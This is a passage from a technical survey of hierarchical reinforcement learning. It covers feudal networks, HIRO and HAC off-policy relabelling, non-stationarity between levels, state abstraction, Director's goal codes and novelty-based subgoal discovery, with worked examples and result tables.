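- **No task reward for the Worker.** A Worker trained on the intrinsic reward alone did better than the three variants above but not as well as the full network.
- **No dilation.** With an ordinary LSTM in the Manager, training failed completely, probably because the gradient became unmanageable over 400 steps.
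- **A horizon of one step.** This hurt, but less than the other changes.

The last result fits poorly with the usual explanation of why FuN works. If the main benefit came from planning in ten-step units, cutting the horizon to one step should have removed most of it. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that the Manager still captures something useful about the environment and passes it to the Worker. Simply having two levels that learn from differently discounted rewards may help.

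The weight of the intrinsic reward, α, affected scores in some games. Scores clearly rose with α in Gravitar and Amidar, while in other games the best value was below 1. No single value suits every game, so α is another hyperparameter to tune.

Giving the Worker the task reward also raises doubt about whether the Manager helps, since the Worker could in principle learn the task alone. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) raise this doubt in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* and say that FuN showed no clear benefit over the flat baseline. That second criticism seems too harsh given the results in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge. The ablation without task reward partly answers the doubt about the Manager. In that ablation, the Worker could learn about the task only through the goals and still did fairly well, so the goals must have carried useful information.

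### The same parts on a walking robot

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested FuN's ideas in a different setting. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to collect apples while avoiding bombs, walk through a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a gap and cross it. Their own two-level agent uses changes in the robot's raw position readings as goals, and its lower level earns more the closer it gets to the target. They replaced parts of this agent with the corresponding parts of FuN, one at a time and then together. The Gather column gives the average score (apples minus bombs) and the others give success rates, for the best policy found within ten million steps, averaged over ten runs:

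| Version | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| With transition policy gradient | 0.41 | 0% | 56% | 1% |
| With cosine reward | 0.85 | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| With learned latent state for goals | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using a learned latent state hurt performance the most. Nachum and colleagues explain that such a state is arbitrary at first, so rewards for moving through it are arbitrary too. Position readings are meaningful from the start of training, so the lower level can start learning to reach positions before the agent has found the task reward.

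This is strong evidence about the parts but weaker about FuN as a whole. FuN's code wasn't public, so the experimenters rebuilt its parts inside their own agent. They left out the dilated LSTM because the robot's readings already showed the full state. They also don't list giving the lower level the task reward among their changes, though this had helped in the Atari ablations. Position readings are an easy choice for a robot, but an agent that has only a screen doesn't have them.

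### The comparison with option-critic

Vezhnevets and colleagues ran FuN on the four Atari games from the original option-critic experiments. After 200 million steps, FuN scored about the same as option-critic in Seaquest, twice as much in Ms. Pacman, more than three times as much in Zaxxon and more than 20 times as much in Asterix. They read option-critic's scores off the published curves, which showed about 8,000 for Asterix and 6,000 for Zaxxon, so FuN must have scored above 160,000 in Asterix.

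The option-critic agent was built on DQN and used the same settings in all four games. FuN was built on A3C, had a recurrent memory, and was tuned with a search over 100 settings. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that their flat baseline is much stronger than DQN. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of goals with the effects of better learning, memory and tuning.

The A3C version of option-critic in *When Waiting is not an Option* removes one of these differences. Its best Asterix score across all the deliberation costs tried was 8,700, hardly more than the original's, so the choice of A3C alone doesn't explain FuN's lead in that game. But this version still had no recurrent memory and no comparable search over settings, so how much of the lead comes from the feudal design remains unknown.

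Neither design did well on the walking robot. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic, and none performed reasonably well. They think this is mainly because option-critic's options learn only from the task reward, which makes it hard even to learn to walk.

### Changing how often the agent acts

The Manager's goals describe changes in the state, not actions, so in principle they should stay useful if the agent's body or controls change. Vezhnevets and colleagues tested this with the action repeat. They took a FuN agent trained to repeat each action four times and continued its training with a new choice at every frame. Everything in the network that counts time had to be stretched to match. The number of memory groups and the Manager's horizon both went from 10 to 40, and the discount factors rose, because discounting now happens four times as often. (A factor of 0.99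 per four frames corresponds to about 0.9975 per frame.)

The transferred FuN agent clearly beat FuN and flat agents trained from scratch without action repeat, and also beat a flat agent transferred in the same way. Transfer helped FuN in every game tested, but helped the flat agent only in Ms. Pacman.

This result supports the idea that a hierarchy separates what to achieve from how to do it, but it doesn't show how much the Manager contributed, because the experimenters copied the whole network, including the Worker and the encoder. Copying only the Manager and training a new Worker under it would test this more directly. The change was also mild, since the buttons kept their meanings and only the timing changed.

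### When the Manager has no reward to learn from

The Manager learns only from the task reward. If the agent never finds any, R is always zero, V and the advantage settle at zero, and the update no longer changes the goals. The Worker still receives its intrinsic reward and may learn to follow the goals well, but they are arbitrary directions in an arbitrary representation of the screen. Klissarov and colleagues also note that a Manager that has learned little from sparse rewards may send goals that don't help the Worker make progress. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, say that both FuN and option-critic have "no signal to build on" when rewards are rare.

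The 1993 feudal system avoided this because its designers had fixed the commands in advance. FuN learns its goals, so no one has to design them, but it loses that advantage.

Hafner and colleagues addressed the problem in Director, a later feudal agent that learns from images. Its Manager also gets a bonus for reaching states that the agent has rarely seen, so it has something to learn from before the first task reward. In the standard version, the Worker gets no task reward. Director learned to walk an ant-like robot through four mazes using the robot's own camera, with a reward only at the end of each maze. The flat agent it was based on solved only the smallest maze. Director also differs from FuN in how it describes states and trains its policies, so its results can't be attributed to the bonus alone.

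### A horizon fixed by hand

FuN used a horizon of ten steps in every game, whether the agent was crossing an empty room or timing a jump over a skull. Option-critic is designed to learn when a skill should end, though its options tend to shrink to one step. FuN avoids that problem because training doesn't change its horizon, but for the same reason it can't learn to use a longer horizon for the parts of a task that need one.

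Five years later, Director still set a new goal at a fixed interval of eight steps. Its Manager often learned to pick goals much further away than the Worker could get in that time, and to repeat or adjust them as the Worker made progress. This makes the fixed interval less restrictive, but Hafner and colleagues still list it as a limitation, especially for tasks that need precise timing. They suggest changing the goal as soon as the Worker reaches it, or training a separate classifier to decide when to switch, which would bring back something like a termination function.

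## Training the upper level while the lower level changes

The feudal network learns only from recent experience and then discards it. This is wasteful when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot. Off-policy methods store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times, even though an older version of the agent produced it. In a hierarchy, however, the upper level's stored experience goes out of date as the lower level learns, because the same goal then produces different behaviour.

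Suppose a robot stands at position 0 in a corridor, and the upper level sets a goal of moving 5 units in five steps. The untrained lower level moves the robot only 2 units, so the buffer records that a goal of 5, set at position 0, led to position 2. After more training, the lower level would reach position 5, but the upper level is still learning from the old record. If the early lower level always covers 40% of the distance, the upper level may learn to set a goal of 12.5 whenever it needs to move 5. The robot will overshoot once the lower level improves.

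As the lower level learns, the distribution of outcomes for each upper-level choice changes, a problem called non-stationarity. A semi-Markov decision process requires that distribution to be fixed, as it is when the options have already been trained. The lower level's own records of past transitions stay valid, because the next state depends only on the current state and the primitive action, not on which policy chose the action.

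### HIRO

Nachum and colleagues designed HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction) to reuse old experience at both levels. It is the agent in which they tested parts of the feudal network. Its upper level sets a goal g every ten steps, as a desired change in the robot's raw position readings. If the robot is in state s, the target is s + g. When a primitive action leads to s′, the lower level's reward is minus the remaining distance:

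−‖s + g − s′‖

The goal then has to change as well, or the target would move along with the robot. HIRO carries it forward by the rule

new goal = s + g − s′

In the corridor, a robot that moves from 0 to 1 with a goal of 5 gets a reward of −4, and its goal becomes 4, so the target is still position 5. The upper level learns from the task reward summed over the ten steps.

To correct an old record, HIRO replaces its goal with one that would make the current lower level likely to take the logged actions. This is called relabelling. Each candidate goal gets the score

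−½ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the action logged in state sᵢ, gᵢ is the candidate carried forward to that state, and μ is the action the current lower level would choose. If the lower level adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its actions, this score is the log-probability of the logged actions, up to a constant.

Suppose the untrained lower level in the corridor chose moves of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and so stopped at position 2. The trained one moves 1 unit per step until it reaches its target. With a goal of 5, it would move 1 in every logged state, which differs from the last three logged moves and gives a score of −1.5. With a goal of 2, it would choose the logged moves, for a score of 0. The logged moves are therefore about 4.5 times as likely under a goal of 2. HIRO changes the recorded goal to 2, which would lead the current lower level to position 2.

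Searching all possible goals would be too slow, so HIRO scores ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that actually happened, and eight goals sampled at random around that change.

Nachum and colleagues also considered keeping the original goal and weighting each record by how much more or less likely its actions have become. This is correct on average, but the weight is found by multiplying one ratio per step. A record of ten actions counts 1,024 times as much if each action has become twice as likely, and about a thousandth as much if each has become half as likely. The estimates were therefore too noisy to be useful.

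The ablations support the correction, but less strongly than one might expect from the argument for it. HIRO still did quite well in the easier tasks without relabelling, though the correction made a significant difference in the harder ones, Push and Fall.

Another variant removed the non-stationarity by training the lower level on random goals for two million steps, freezing it, and then training the upper level. This beat the full method in Gather, the apple-collecting task, which Nachum and colleagues took as a sign that their correction was still imperfect. It did worse in the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages. A lower level that keeps learning can practise those movements when the ant reaches each stage.

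### Hierarchical Actor-Critic

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), a method that trains each level as if the levels below it were already optimal. An optimal lower level doesn't change, so the upper level's problem stays the same throughout training. Training this way also removes the effect of the lower levels' random exploratory actions.

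The upper level sets a subgoal, which is a state to reach, and the level below has at most H actions to reach it. HAC then stores up to three kinds of record:

- **Hindsight actions.** If the lower level misses the subgoal, HAC replaces the subgoal with the state it did reach. In the corridor, the record becomes "from 0, subgoal 2, reached 2", which is what an optimal lower level would have done with a subgoal of 2.
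- **Hindsight goals.** HAC copies the records and pretends that a state the agent reached was the goal all along. If the task was to reach position 20 and the robot only got to 7, the copies treat 7 as the goal. Every sequence then contains at least one success to learn from.
- **Subgoal tests.** In 30% of cases, the lower levels try to reach the subgoal without any exploratory noise. If they fail, the upper level gets a penalty of −H.

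Hindsight records only contain subgoals that the agent reached, so without the tests the upper level would have no evidence about distant subgoals, and its network might wrongly give them high values. The penalty for a failed test is the lowest value the network can output, so it marks a subgoal as useless. If the lower level could learn to reach a subgoal but can't do so yet, the subgoal's value ends up between the penalty and the value from hindsight records. With H = 10, the penalty is −10, so nine hindsight records with a value of −3 and one failed test would average −3.7. Tests are much rarer than hindsight records, so such a subgoal keeps most of its value while the lower level improves.

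HIRO and HAC treat obstacles differently. Suppose the upper level sets a goal of position 5, but the lower level keeps trying to walk through a wall at position 2. The trained lower level would do the same when given that goal, so HIRO leaves the goal unchanged and correctly records that it leads to position 2. HAC changes the subgoal to 2, so it can learn that 5 is out of reach only by testing that subgoal.

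HAC also restricts the upper level's reward, which can depend only on where the lower level ends up, because the path an optimal lower level would take is unknown. Levy and colleagues used a reward of −1 for every subgoal until the agent reaches the goal, and 0 when it does. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, give an example of what this excludes, in which two lower-level policies reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. Replacing the subgoal with the end point can't make those returns interchangeable.

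Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, with 50 runs per grid task and at least seven per robot task. Agents with more levels did better in every task, even though the one-level agents also used hindsight goals. The three-level agents were the first to learn all three levels at once in tasks with continuous states and actions.

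In ablations with three-level agents, removing the tests made the upper levels choose impossibly distant subgoals, which had high values. Penalising every missed subgoal, even when exploratory noise might have caused the miss, also hurt performance. The upper levels probably began choosing subgoals that were too close, so they had to learn longer sequences of subgoals.

### Which relabelling works better

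Two-level HAC clearly beat HIRO on all three robot tasks that Levy and colleagues used to compare them. But HIRO has no hindsight goals, which are especially useful when rewards are rare, as they were in these tasks. So the result doesn't show which correction is better.

*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) isolates the relabelling methods more closely. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports five runs per method in the ant maze. Both kinds of relabelling learned faster than none, and HIRO's did better than HAC's. HIRO also came out ahead of a variant with HAC-style relabelling on the four ant tasks used by Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*

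### Learning about the goal that was actually set

As a side effect of HIRO's correction, the relabelled corridor record contains evidence about a goal of 2 but none about the goal of 5 that the upper level chose. In 16 agents trained with relabelling, Liu and Jing found that only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs kept the original goal. These agents used variants of Liu and Jing's own method, so the figure for HIRO may differ.

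Their method, hierarchical time-aware bootstrapping (HTB), learns the value of a chosen goal one primitive action at a time. Let t be the number of steps left before the upper level chooses again, and g′ the goal after carrying it forward. The value of taking action a is the average of

r + Vₜ₋₁(s′, g′) if t is greater than 1

r + γV_H(s′, next goal) if t = 1

where H is the number of steps between upper-level decisions. The value must depend on t because a goal that earns 1 per step is worth more with five steps left than with one.

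An old record remains valid for HTB because it includes the primitive action. In the corridor, the logged moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are useful for evaluating a goal of 5, since the trained lower level would make them too. The old lower level stood still at position 2, so HTB needs another record that contains a forward step from there. It can combine steps from different records to estimate the value of a goal of 5, even if no stored attempt at that goal succeeded. If the buffer contains no forward step from position 2, the network has to extrapolate that step's value from other data.

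HTB gives these one-step updates a weight of 5% and relabelled multi-step returns the other 95%. Including the one-step updates raised the success rate in Fall by 19.2 percentage points compared with multi-step returns alone.

Relabelling sometimes lowered performance. In a simulated reaching task with sparse rewards, turning it off raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%. Average success was higher without relabelling in 60 of the 64 settings that Liu and Jing compared across their reaching tasks. In Push and Fall, whether it helped depended on the weight of the one-step updates. Relabelling is therefore hard to recommend as a default, even though the reason for it is sound.

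### Choosing goals with predictable results

Another way to reduce the problem is to favour goals that the lower level already carries out reliably. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) trains a network to predict the distribution of states in which the lower level will end up when given a goal. The upper level's reward includes a penalty for goals whose predicted distribution is wide. For example, if the robot often gets stuck in a narrow doorway but reliably reaches a nearby junction, the upper level learns to prefer the junction. The prediction network also learns from stored experience, so its estimates can lag behind the lower level's progress.

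Both 2026 papers reran HIRO, with five runs per method:

| Method | Steps | Fall | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIRO, 2018 results | 10 million | 66% | 92% |
| HIRO, rerun for HTB | 10 million | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| HTB | 10 million | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| HIRO, rerun for S3 | 5 million | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| S3 | 5 million | 37.4% | 18.6% |

The new methods clearly beat the reruns in Fall, but the differences in Push could be due to chance. Neither method comes close to HIRO's original 2018 results. Those results used the best policy found during each run, which explains some of the gap, and the S3 runs were half as long. Even so, the reruns suggest that HIRO's performance depends heavily on the implementation, so a method that beats a rerun does not necessarily improve on the 2018 agent.

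### Fixing the lower level, and what theory adds

Some recent systems avoid the problem by not training the lower level. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes a lower level with no learnable parameters, so a given upper-level choice always has the same distribution of results. The designer then has to supply a lower level that is good enough for the task.

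There is also some theory for learning both levels together. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) show that the experience their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the low-level dynamics meet two conditions. For tasks with a sparse reward at a goal, their bound is lower than that for the equivalent flat algorithm. The result covers one algorithm, and Klissarov and colleagues still describe the understanding of non-stationarity in hierarchies as limited in both theory and practice.

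Changes in the lower level also affect initiation sets, the states where an option may start. If an agent learns these sets from the option's past successes, early failures in a state make it avoid starting the option there. The option then gets no practice in that state, so the initiation set can keep shrinking even though the option could have improved. One remedy is a bonus for starting options where they are most likely to improve.

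### Option-critic and the cost of fresh data

Option-critic trains all its parts on the task return, mostly with current data. The upper level still has to adapt as the options change, but it doesn't have to learn from choices that an outdated lower level carried out millions of steps ago.

The Atari version of option-critic is a partial exception because its critic learns Q(s, o) from stored experience, and the value of an option depends on what the option did at the time. If option 3 used to go left and now goes right, an old record gives the wrong result for choosing option 3 today. Nachum and colleagues note that HIRO was built to correct this same problem. Learning Q(s, o, a) instead, as in HTB, solves it because the record then includes the action.

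Training only on fresh experience requires far more of it. Each step in the ant simulations represents a tenth of a second, so HIRO's ten million steps amount to about 12 days of movement. The 200 million steps in the feudal network's Atari comparison would take almost eight months at that rate. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but these durations show why reusing experience matters for robots.

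An agent can also learn options from old data if it relabels the options in that data. The hindsight method of Wulfmeier and colleagues does this, much as HIRO's correction relabels goals. HIRO picks the one candidate goal that best explains the logged actions, whereas the hindsight method keeps a probability for every option. On standard simulated robot tasks, the hindsight method learned more efficiently than option-critic and other methods that need fresh data.

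## How the state is simplified for goals and subgoals

HIRO's goals specify a hand-picked set of details about the state. An agent that sees only a screen has to learn which details matter, and if it leaves out an important one, it may be unable to make good decisions.

### What an abstraction has to preserve

An example is a corridor of three cells, with a key in the left cell and a locked door in the right one. The agent starts in the middle, picks up the key by entering the left cell, and gets a reward of 1 for entering the right cell with the key. The full state is the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The best policy goes left once and then right twice, for a discounted return of 0.9² = 0.81 at γ = 0.9.

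If the description leaves out the key, the middle cell looks the same before and after the agent fetches the key. An agent that always goes left from there never reaches the door, and one that always goes right never gets the key. Without memory, the agent's best policy is to choose left or right with equal probability each time, which earns about 0.57 on average. The gap between the best policy on full states and the best policy on abstract states, which Abel calls the value loss, is about 0.24 here.

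The shorter description also loses the Markov property, because the reward for entering the right cell depends on where the agent went earlier.

Bisimulation is a strict condition for merging states. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) describes it, two states may merge only if every action gives them the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state. States with and without the key therefore can't all be merged, because going right from the middle gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. States that differ only in whether a randomly flickering lamp is on can be merged.

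*An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) is based on homomorphisms, which can also match different actions. Suppose a second corridor is the mirror image of the first, with the key on the right. Bisimulation keeps the middle cells of the two corridors separate because "left" leads towards the key in the first and away from it in the second. A homomorphism can merge these cells by mapping "left" in the first corridor and "right" in the second to the same abstract action, "towards the key".

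*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* uses a weaker condition, dropping a detail if it doesn't affect optimal behaviour, even if it changes the rewards or transitions. If part of a corridor is slippery but going right is still best everywhere, the agent can ignore the slipperiness once it knows the policy. But the merged states have different values, and averaging them can mislead the agent while it is still learning.

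*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies abstractions that merge nearly equivalent states, because requiring exact equivalence is of little use when no two situations are quite alike.

Options can make a coarse state description good enough. Suppose the agent in the corridor has two options, "walk to the key" and "walk to the door", and the upper level receives only the agent's position. The upper level picks the first option in the middle cell and the second in the left cell. The second option passes through the middle without stopping, so the upper level never has to choose there while the agent holds the key. The return is again 0.81, because the running option serves as a memory. This benefit disappears if each option lasts only one step.

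*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives a formal condition for combining state and temporal abstraction. Suppose a high-level model of the four-rooms grid gives a high probability of moving from one room to the next. The model is realizable if some option can make that move with high probability and in few steps. The time this takes depends on which doorway the agent entered by, so the high-level model may use the previous room as well as the current one. A good high-level policy then translates into a near-optimal combination of options. The experience the algorithm needs to learn these options grows only polynomially, but someone has to supply the division into rooms.

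### A homomorphism that includes options

*Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends homomorphisms to agents with options. Its model has no separate termination function. At every step, the upper level picks an option, possibly the same one again, given the state and the previous option. The pair e = (state, previous option) serves as the state, as in Zhang and Whiteson's upper level. Each choice consists of a primitive action a and an option o.

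The abstraction has two parts. A map f turns each pair e into an abstract pair, and a map gₑ turns each choice available there into an abstract choice. Together they form a homomorphism if two conditions hold:

- The abstract reward R̄(f(e), gₑ(a, o)) equals the original reward R(e, (a, o)).
- The probability that the abstract choice leads to some abstract pair equals the total probability that the original choice leads to any of the pairs that f maps to it.

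The abstract state must also depend only on the original state, whichever option was running.

Li and colleagues proved that, under the demanding condition that rewards and transitions match exactly everywhere, every choice has the same optimal value in the original and abstract processes. Any policy for the abstract process also translates into a policy for the original one with the same value, so an agent could solve the smaller problem without losing any value.

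The guarantee is weaker for the variational objective that their algorithm maximises, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The abstract policy's score is only a lower bound on the translated policy's score. The gap is the randomness in choosing among original actions that the abstraction treats as one. If an abstract action stands for two equally likely original actions, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69, per step.

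Improving the abstract policy can lower the original objective if abstract actions stand for different numbers of original ones, although Li and colleagues conclude that improvement is guaranteed. Suppose A stands for one original action and gives a reward of 1, while B stands for four equally likely actions and gives a reward of 0.5. Switching from B to A raises the abstract score from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the original score from 0.5 + log 4, or about 1.89, to 1.

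Their main experiments test the algorithm, called VMOC, which reuses old experience and represents each option as a learned vector. The experiments neither involve learning a homomorphism nor measure how nearly one holds. On ten simulated robot tasks, with four options and ten runs per task, VMOC beat six option-based methods and flat PPO on all but one task. The comparison leaves out soft actor-critic, the flat method on which VMOC builds. PPO needs fresh experience, so VMOC's lead may come from reusing data and encouraging randomness rather than from its options.

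Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to compress worked solutions into a short sequence of option symbols and to answer from those. This stage used example solutions and no reinforcement learning. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model trained to write out its reasoning, or trained on answers alone:

| Test | Option symbols | Written reasoning | Answers alone |
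| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8k-Aug (school mathematics) | 37.5% | 60.8% | 28.7% |
| CommonSense (logical reasoning) | 78.1% | 68.2% | 74.9% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 31.3% | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 15.6% | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| MultiArith (several calculations) | 62.5% | 99.3% | 69.2% |

The option symbols gave the best result of any method on CommonSense, but on SVAMP and MultiArith they did worse than training on answers alone. Li and colleagues describe the GSM-Hard score as the best, but written reasoning scored slightly higher in their own figures.

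### A goal space with a bound on lost value

Option-critic has no explicit abstract state. The task reward shapes its encoder, but the method doesn't specify which screens the agent should treat as the same. Cipollone and colleagues note that options usually leave the state space unchanged, which makes skills harder to reuse. For example, an option that has learned to open a red door may not work on a blue one.

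A feudal network sets goals in the Manager's latent state space, which it learns from the task reward. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) object that such a space is under-defined, because some useful sub-tasks may have no goal that expresses them. Using the whole observation as the goal would lose nothing, but the upper level would then have to output entire target images. Nachum and colleagues looked for a learned space between these extremes, with a limit on how much value the agent can lose by using it.

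In this design, a function f maps each state to a short list of numbers. Every c steps, the upper level picks one such list as the goal, and the lower level tries to bring f(state) close to it. The upper level still sees the full state, so only its goals are simpler. In the corridor, it could use positions as goals and still know whether the agent had the key. But if picking up the key took a separate action, a position could not express the goal of picking it up.

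To define the loss, they compare an upper level that may pick any behaviour lasting c steps with one that may pick only goals. The loss is the largest difference in value between the two, over all states. For c = 1, suppose that for every action in every state, some goal makes the lower level produce almost the same probabilities for the next state. "Almost" means that no event's probability differs by more than ε. Then the loss is at most

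2γ / (1 − γ)² × (largest absolute reward) × ε

At γ = 0.99 with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss is 19,800ε. An ε of 1% gives a bound of 198, which is almost useless because values lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200. Guaranteeing a loss below 2 requires an ε of about 0.0001. With c = 10, the factor multiplying ε falls to about 2,070 because errors build up over fewer upper-level decisions, but the goals then have to reproduce every possible ten-step behaviour.

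The theory suggests a way to train f. The agent takes a stored state and the c actions that followed it, and a second network predicts which goal z those actions carry out. Leaving aside some weights, the training loss for each state the agent reached is

D(f(reached state), z) + log of the average of exp(−D(f(random state), z))

where D is a distance and the random states come from the replay buffer. The first term pulls the predicted goal towards what actually happened, and the second pushes it away from everything else. If the reached state is at a distance of 0.1 and all the random ones are at 3, the loss is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9. Mapping every state to the same point gives a loss of 0, so f can't do well by throwing all the details away.

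The theorem requires the worst-case error to be small, but training reduces the average error over stored experience. A rarely visited state can therefore have a large error and barely affect the loss. The bound is a reason to use this training method, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular trained agent.

The method worked on simulated ant tasks. The experimenters replaced the ant's position readings with a coarse overhead view, five pixels by five, and the learned space still traced the ant's path much as its position would. In ten runs of ten million steps each, it was the only learned representation that came close to hand-picked positions, except on simple tasks where a moving point replaced the ant. Most alternatives, including learning the space from reward and using the whole observation, made no progress. When the ant had to push a block through a corridor, the learned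 space depended more on the block's position than on the ant's, which suits the task because the reward depends mainly on the block.

When the agent learns its goal space during training, the space keeps shifting, which makes it harder for the upper level to explore. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the space stable by adding a term to the training loss. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single map from states to goals with a probability distribution over maps.

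### Director's goal codes

Director, the later feudal agent from Hafner and colleagues, starts from a much fuller description of the state. It learns a world model, a network that compresses the images seen so far into 1,024 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The network is trained to reconstruct the current image and predict the reward from these numbers.

Choosing 1,024 numbers as a goal would be hard for the Manager, so a second network compresses them into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. There are about 16.8 million such codes, but the Manager only has to choose one of eight values for each symbol. Codes can share symbols, which helps the Manager apply what it learned about one goal to others. A decoder then turns the code back into 1,024 numbers, which the Worker receives as its goal.

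The Worker's reward in Director also fixes a weakness of FuN's cosine, which ignores distance. Director's reward multiplies the matching entries of the goal and the state, adds the products, and divides the sum by the square of the longer vector's length. If the goal is (3, 4) and the state is (0.6, 0.8), the vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1. Director's reward is only 5/25 = 0.2, and it reaches 1 when the state matches the goal.

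The code network's reconstruction error also serves as the Manager's exploration bonus, because the network reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. Both levels train on sequences that the world model generates with their current policies, so Director doesn't need HIRO's correction for outdated data.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on Pin Pad, where the agent moves a square over coloured pads and gets a reward only after activating all of them in the right order. In results averaged over five runs, Director learned to do this with three to six pads. A flat agent with its own exploration bonus struggled with five pads and failed with six.

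Director's goals are easy to inspect because the world model can turn them into images. In Crafter, a survival game, the Manager's goals for collecting wood and tools showed more of these items in the inventory display. But the code is trained for accurate reconstruction, which is a different standard from the one in the bound on lost value. A key may cover so few pixels that losing it adds little reconstruction error, while a wall's colour takes up much of the image.

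*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes later agents that also use world models but search for a plan instead of using a trained policy. They learn these models at several time scales from recorded data.

Each of Director's goals still specifies all 1,024 numbers, whether or not they matter at the time. Hafner and colleagues suggested adding masks so the Manager could set targets for only the relevant part of the state.

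### Subgoals that ignore most of the screen

*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) argues that most methods for discovering options share a fault it calls state-reaching. For example, a robot that has once grasped a cup on a cluttered table learns to recreate the whole scene, including the position of every other object. If the scene has ten irrelevant details with two possible values each, "cup in hand" corresponds to 1,024 full states. An agent that treats each of these states as a separate subgoal needs up to 1,024 options for one skill.

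Their agent instead works out which part of a scene was new. It has a network that estimates novelty as roughly 1/√N, where N is how often the agent has seen similar states. A state seen four times scores 0.5, and one seen 100 times scores 0.1. The agent discovers options in a loop:

1. It picks an option, runs it until it reaches its subgoal, and explores from there.
2. If the highest novelty along the way is more than one standard deviation above the running average, it takes the most novel state and compares it with dull states from the same stretch of exploration.
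3. An image-processing method divides the novel screen into candidate features, such as objects.
4. The agent estimates how much each feature contributed to the novelty and keeps only those that contributed a lot.
5. It builds a subgoal classifier, which compares only those parts of the screen with the stored example and ignores the rest.

The classifier becomes the termination function of a new option and supplies its reward, which is 1 for reaching the subgoal. One network learns the policies of all the options. Its inputs are the current screen and a picture of the subgoal with everything irrelevant blanked out. The policy can therefore use details left out of the subgoal picture, for example to avoid an enemy on the way.

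In step 4, the simpler version resets one feature at a time to its value in a dull state. Suppose the novel screen scores 0.8. Resetting the key lowers the score to 0.2, and resetting the agent's position lowers it only to 0.75. The threshold is a drop of 0.1, so the classifier checks the key and ignores the position.

This version can miss features that overlap. A new room might have a new colour and a new layout, either of which would make it look novel on its own. Resetting only one leaves the score high, so neither seems to matter. For Montezuma's Revenge, Bagaria and colleagues therefore used an approximation to Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The colour and the layout would each get half the credit.

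The three test domains all give the agent images as input and rare rewards. In MiniGrid KeyCorridor, the agent has to search several rooms, fetch a key and unlock a door. In Visual Taxi, it picks up a passenger on a 10 by 10 grid and drives to one of eight destinations. Both give a reward only when the whole task is complete. The third domain is Montezuma's Revenge.

The three baselines were a flat agent called R2D2, a flat agent with a novelty bonus, and a whole-image version of the new method. The whole-image agent discovered and trained options in the same way as the new agent, but its classifiers required nearly every pixel to match. Over five runs per method, the new agent had the best final performance in all three domains. The whole-image agent beat the flat novelty agent in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two.

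An agent that often fails to reach its subgoals also explores less, so it finds fewer new ones. To remove this effect, Bagaria and colleagues gave both hierarchical agents the same fixed set of novel states in a further test in Montezuma's Revenge. Over four runs, the new agent scored about 1,100 on average and the whole-image agent scored 0, probably because an exact screen is too specific a subgoal for the option's policy to learn to reach.

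The classifiers applied beyond the scenes that produced them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a classifier fired on a median of 71.4 states, with a reported spread of ±11. Some were narrow, such as one that fired only when the player picked up the key with exactly one life left. Others fired whenever the player was in a certain part of the screen, in any room. The number of options began to level off at around 200, partly because the agent skips a new subgoal if an existing classifier fires nearby.

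This is good evidence that matching whole screens exactly is a bad way to define subgoals, but weaker evidence against methods such as Director, which reward the Worker for partial similarity. The whole-image agent also reused the new method's settings, which kept the comparison controlled but may not have suited that agent. The scores in Montezuma's Revenge are modest. Most settings in a sensitivity test reached at least a little over 1,000 points, whereas Mhammedi and Cohan list a much higher score for an earlier flat agent with a novelty bonus, though the training conditions may differ.

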